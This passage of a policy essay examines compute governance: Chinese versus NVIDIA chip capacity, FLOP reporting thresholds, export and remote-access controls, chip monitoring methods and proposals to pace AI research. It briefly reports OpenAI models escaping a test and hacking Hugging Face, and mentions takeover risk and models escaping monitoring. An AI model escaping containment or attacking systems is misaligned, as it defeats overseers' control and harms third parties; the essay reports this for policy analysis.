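The links between chips matter more. Huawei's new system connects up to 8,192 Ascend chips, each able to send a terabyte per second, while each NVIDIA B300 can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the other 71 GPUs in its rack. Relative to 4-bit arithmetic speed, the Ascend has more than seven times the B300's link bandwidth. But Epoch AI points out that NVIDIA's GPUs can all use their full bandwidth at once, while traffic between distant chips in Huawei's system must pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how much this slows training.

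More chips also mean more failures. If Horinger's chips were as reliable as Meta's GPUs, a run that used them all would stop about every 25 minutes, compared with nearly 90 minutes for the equivalent number of B300s.

Huawei's software is another difficulty. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA. Meituan, however, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, but thinks they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost.

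The main obstacle is that China cannot make enough of the weaker chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and NVIDIA 5.9 million. In H100 equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and NVIDIA 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of NVIDIA's. Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can supply, and the company has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

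Huawei's compute is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of its 2026 chips will probably use slower memory instead, which suits them better to reading a user's text than to generating a reply. Another 430,000 depend on HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in. Counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable memory and does 2.7 times as much arithmetic with each gigabyte, which together make a compute gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap should fall to 11-fold, but the gap in arithmetic per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, so NVIDIA would still produce about 100 times as much compute.

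Replacing good chips with weaker ones therefore uses more of the part that China lacks most. This shortage is likely to ease only slowly. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch expects NVIDIA to make in 2028.

### How capability spreads

Companies without large clusters can still use capable models because some developers publish their weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Chris McGuire, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it the best open-weight model. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American developers six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of five Rubin GPUs,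 which a small company could buy or rent.

Open models can already do things that recently required a frontier model or considerable expertise. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Z.ai's GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received, and worked out how to exploit the flaws those fixes addressed. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

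The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has also fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost about $80 in a year and $6 in two.

Renting lets more organisations train models as well as use them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, so a developer can reach the frontier without owning a data centre. But newcomers have to compete with those two companies for the same chips, and rental prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, probably because the two were reserving so much capacity.

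Open weights and falling prices mostly give people access to last year's abilities, while access to the frontier still takes a large research budget. The methods that make an old level of performance cheaper also help the leaders reach a new one, so the lag behind them may not shrink as prices fall, and could even grow. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) lists among the pressures on Chinese developers a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs.

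Organisations with the same model can also differ greatly in how much they can do with it. A company with five GPUs can run K3 for a few users at a time, while one with a million GPUs could run 200,000 copies.

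## What can be governed by governing hardware?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware is a better target for a government that wants to influence AI development than data, algorithms, finished models or the people who build them. Data, algorithms and models are easy to copy, and free societies limit a government's power over where people work and what they study.

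"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" gives four reasons why governments can regulate AI through hardware. Hardware is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. (Nobody can download a copy of a chip, unlike the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s.) It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms can make the best chips, so governments have only a few places to watch.

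All four reasons depend on how training works. Developers divide a large run among thousands of closely linked chips, usually at one site, where the power and cooling equipment is easy to see. Cottier and Bye could estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images of its cooling units. Withholding chips matters because a single GPU would have needed 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. The amount of arithmetic can be calculated from the numbers of parameters and tokens, however a developer divides the work. Few firms can supply the chips because large runs benefit from dense arithmetic, fast memory and fast links, and hardware with these features is hard to manufacture.

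If training changed, some of these properties would fail sooner than others:

| Property | If training needed little hardware | If training needed few fast links |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Lost, since a run could fit in an office | Weaker, since the chips could be in many buildings |
| Excludable | Lost, since many people already own enough computers | Weaker, since more owners could pool their chips |
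| Quantifiable | Of little use, with too many computers to count | Intact, if someone adds up the sites |
| Few makers | Of little use, since existing computers would do | Mostly intact, since advanced chips and memory would still come from a few firms |

Cheap training would therefore destroy the case for governing hardware, while training over slow links would only weaken it.

Sastry and colleagues describe three things governments could do by controlling hardware: see who is training large models, steer chips towards work they want to encourage, and enforce rules by withholding chips or limiting what the chips can do. They also argue that regulating the use of models is not enough, because a copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, thieves can steal the weights, and a pathogen designed with a model's help could do harm far from the computer that ran it.

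### Reporting thresholds

The simplest instrument is a threshold: developers have extra duties if a training run uses more than a certain number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that the model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

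California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Renting the chips for a training run costs about $140 million at California's threshold and a tenth of that at the EU threshold. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds.

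A 2023 US executive order also required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The reporting requirement therefore depended on the links between chips as well as their number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Ansari points out that these rules rely on figures companies report themselves. Neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check them.

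### Do thresholds catch the right models?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's first AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

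Sam McCandlish of Anthropic criticizes reliance on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, which he says can miss capable models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below it. IT之家 reports that the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

An Anthropic draft of a federal bill uses the same figure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* also reports his argument that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. A revenue test like California's would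 address much of this objection. Without one, Sacks is probably right that the bill would cover more developers over time, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP gets cheaper with every generation of chips.

Other researchers want to raise the EU's threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the largest runs have grown so much. The disagreement comes partly from using one number for two purposes. The threshold has to rise with the largest runs to keep singling out the biggest developers. But better training methods reduce the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, so a threshold meant to catch that ability has to fall. If that compute falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. The AI Act allows changes to its threshold but has no formula for making them.

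Developers have also proposed measures other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers this much better than compute alone, because greater efficiency seems to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI research. But pre-training loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

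*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that a limit on loss would help, but less than other proposals, partly because developers could game it. Anthropic prefers to combine several tests, including how capable the finished model is, how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

Compute still has one advantage over all of these, because a developer can estimate it before the run begins. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must test their models, though it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

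### Which property of a chip should export controls restrict?

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more and its performance score was at least 4,800. The score, now called total processing performance or TPP, is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. NVIDIA's A100 does 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992.

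Because the rule included the speed of the links between chips, it could restrict chips suited to large training runs without restricting gaming cards, which lack such fast links. NVIDIA then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

The slower links reduced training speed only slightly. When eight GPUs share every layer of Llama 3.1 405B, each receives about 237 gigabytes for every six seconds of arithmetic. Receiving this data takes about half a second on H100s, whose links run at 900 gigabytes per second counting both directions, and 1.2 seconds on H800s, so the H800s take about a tenth longer overall. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

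New rules in October 2023 kept the licensing requirement for China but changed the criteria for chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The rules dropped the limit on links, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. Chips with lower scores also needed one if they had enough performance per square millimetre. The new criteria covered the H800, but also NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card.

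NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which made it weak for pre-training. But its links were as fast as the H100's, and its memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second, was about a fifth higher. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text, so the H20 was well suited to serving users and generating rollouts. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed an export licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth.

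Restricting only the links between chips barely slowed training, and chips restricted only in arithmetic still generated text well. A control on performance has to cover arithmetic, memory and links together, or regulators will have to revise it whenever developers start using chips differently. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* similarly suggests that regulators consider memory and the networking equipment inside servers when setting export controls.

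### Selling chips and renting them out

US policy in 2026 has loosened one control and tightened another. In December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory.

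The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, followed in January with a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, BIS reviews licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote access.

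In November BIS turned to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop remote computing from undermining the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres linked to work as one count together towards that threshold.

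That threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would take just over a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed Meta measured. It also equals about 86 Rubin GPUs, little more than one rack, so a fixed limit covers smaller installations as chips improve.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that would also have controlled some model weights.

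Enforcement has been weaker than the rules suggest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. At the power Llama's cluster used per GPU, that would be about 900,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling was the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, which is broadly compatible. Ansari notes that export controls assume someone can check where chips go after the sale, but do not provide a way to do it.

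### Checking what chips are doing

Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to working. Five monitoring methods give an idea of the range:

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which chips customers use, for how long and how they are linked | Usable now |
| Software that classifies jobs | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if operators cooperate |
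| Identity checks on large customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site runs many chips | Usable now for rough detection |
| Counters built into chips | How much arithmetic each chip has done | Needs research |

The classifiers rely on patterns such as steady power use and heavy network traffic, which large training runs produce because all the chips work and exchange results at the same time. In one set of tests, they recognised training 95% of the time across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested them against uncooperative operators, and their accuracy falls when a run spans several providers. Power use alone is even less reliable as a sign of training, because climate simulations can also keep a large cluster busy.

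A counter inside the chip would measure arithmetic more directly. In one design, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This design would be easier to protect physically, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.

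Sastry and colleagues also discuss physically limiting how many other chips each chip can connect to. Chips limited this way could still do many kinds of work in small groups but would be much less useful for a large training run. Of all the proposals, this one depends most on large training runs continuing to need fast links between chips.

International agreements would need the strongest checks, and Ansari finds that these are the least mature. Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, and the new chips would need another four years to become common enough. If work started today, that would happen between 2032 and 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would give governments less leverage to require the meters. Because no chip can be completely tamper-proof against a state, Ansari suggests aiming for hardware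 that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

### When a run spreads across several sites

Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo weaken the assumption that a large run occupies one large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that runs spread across sites would be harder to detect and, if no central organisation controlled them, harder to shut down. It calls for better monitoring and for cloud companies to share information, since each might see only part of a run.

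The paper qualifies its warning by noting that these methods reduce communication but not arithmetic. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP still needs about 32,000 H100s for three months, which together draw about 50 megawatts. Dividing the chips among a few sites makes each site less conspicuous, but each would still be an industrial installation that needs a supply of chips. Splitting up training would therefore weaken controls on chip sales less than it would weaken methods that look for giant data centres.

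Better training methods threaten verification more than slower links do, because they reduce the amount of arithmetic that training requires. In a discussion on LessWrong, backslashN called the small size of Anthropic's runs "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If smaller clusters are enough for dangerous use, inspectors have more clusters to find. Another participant in the discussion concluded that a pause under such a plan could not last as long.

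Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guesses that matching Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods. If he is right, verification is still possible today. Each further gain in efficiency would make verification harder, so an agreement would have to lower its limits over time or restrict the research that produces those gains.

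### What happens after pre-training

Reinforcement learning and everyday use of models account for a growing share of compute, and FLOP thresholds are a poor gauge of both. Generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so a developer can run many chips for months to generate rollouts and add relatively few FLOP to the total.

A law can count reinforcement learning towards its threshold, as California's does by including training after the initial run. It could also count chip-hours instead of FLOP, which would better reflect how much hardware a developer devotes to the work.

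A model's use after training is harder to govern. Five Rubin GPUs can hold a leading open model, and Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance will do little about small deployments. They argue that compute governance can still identify who can run models at the largest scale. This helps with risks that grow with the number of copies, such as a company using hundreds of thousands of agents for research, but not with harm that a single copy could do.

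### Pacing AI by moving compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes regulating how a company divides up all its compute, instead of the size of any one run. The first part of the proposal is disclosure. A company would log every job in GPU-hours, adjust for chip quality, and sort the jobs by purpose using both AI and human judgement. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

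The second part is to move compute from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety. In an illustrative company, that research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

This approach suits the way AI research uses hardware. Each experiment is a separate run that may fall far below any threshold, even if the experiments together use far more compute than training the final model. Company-wide accounts would include them all. Tadepalli also concludes that the importance of research compute in Anthropic's recent acceleration is a reason to favour rules that restrict such compute.

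Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. As a rough check, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total, with labour unchanged, would slow software progress to about 52% of its previous speed under the formula Tadepalli used. Larsen and Dean intend the cap to also cover the AI agents that do much of the labour, which would slow progress further.

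But a cap on the share of compute does not limit the amount. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of its compute in about a year will equal 64% of today's total. A longer delay would require a cap that falls over time or a limit on total compute.

Sorting the jobs may be the weakest step, because safety research can also make models more capable and conversations with customers can become training data. Larsen and Dean say that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work, that they published quickly, and that they are not very confident in any given detail. They think a one-year delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the time to set up stronger rules. The disclosures could be useful even without the cap, since any agreement to slow down needs a way to check that companies are not doing the restricted work on other chips.

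### Is computing too general to govern?

Sceptics argue that governing computing in general is unworkable because computers are general-purpose machines owned by billions of people. Sastry and colleagues largely agree, and recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from regulation. The chips that matter for frontier training are specialised, expensive and mostly owned by five companies, so a regulator can inspect a few hundred large data centres without monitoring personal computers.

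But this boundary is difficult to maintain. The 2023 export rules covered a gaming card, and the new limit on remote access is already close to a single rack. As chips improve and training needs less compute, governments have to regulate smaller and more ordinary machines to keep controlling the same abilities. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the list of controlled technology periodically, but reviews cannot remove the trade-off between keeping the rules narrow and keeping them effective over time.

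Smuggling is better evidence for the sceptics, since it shows that a determined buyer can get restricted chips. Even so, the United States has added about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China since 2022, though export controls are only one reason. The controls have not kept advanced chips out of China, but they have probably limited how many it has, so they are more useful for slowing large-scale research and deployment than for preventing the development of any one model.

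### Would control of hardware concentrate power?

Whoever controls access to large numbers of chips also has power over who may build advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues list this power among the main risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. A government could use licences to favour allies or domestic companies, or to raise money. The 25% payment on H200 sales already gives the United States a financial interest in a control it introduced for national security.

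One safeguard would be to require several parties to approve a risky training run, so that no government or company could decide alone. Sastry and colleagues also recommend legal safeguards, monitoring methods that protect privacy, and limiting hardware controls to risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. Governments could also use their influence over chips to widen access, for example by giving more computing time to universities and poorer countries.

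Supporters of decentralised training want to spread the ability to build models as widely as possible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists protection against concentrated power among the possible benefits, but still expects large companies to keep their lead. Without hardware regulation, most decisions would therefore stay with the few companies that already control the chips, and volunteers would not have an equal chance. Licensing would give governments a share of that power and might make it harder for new companies to compete.
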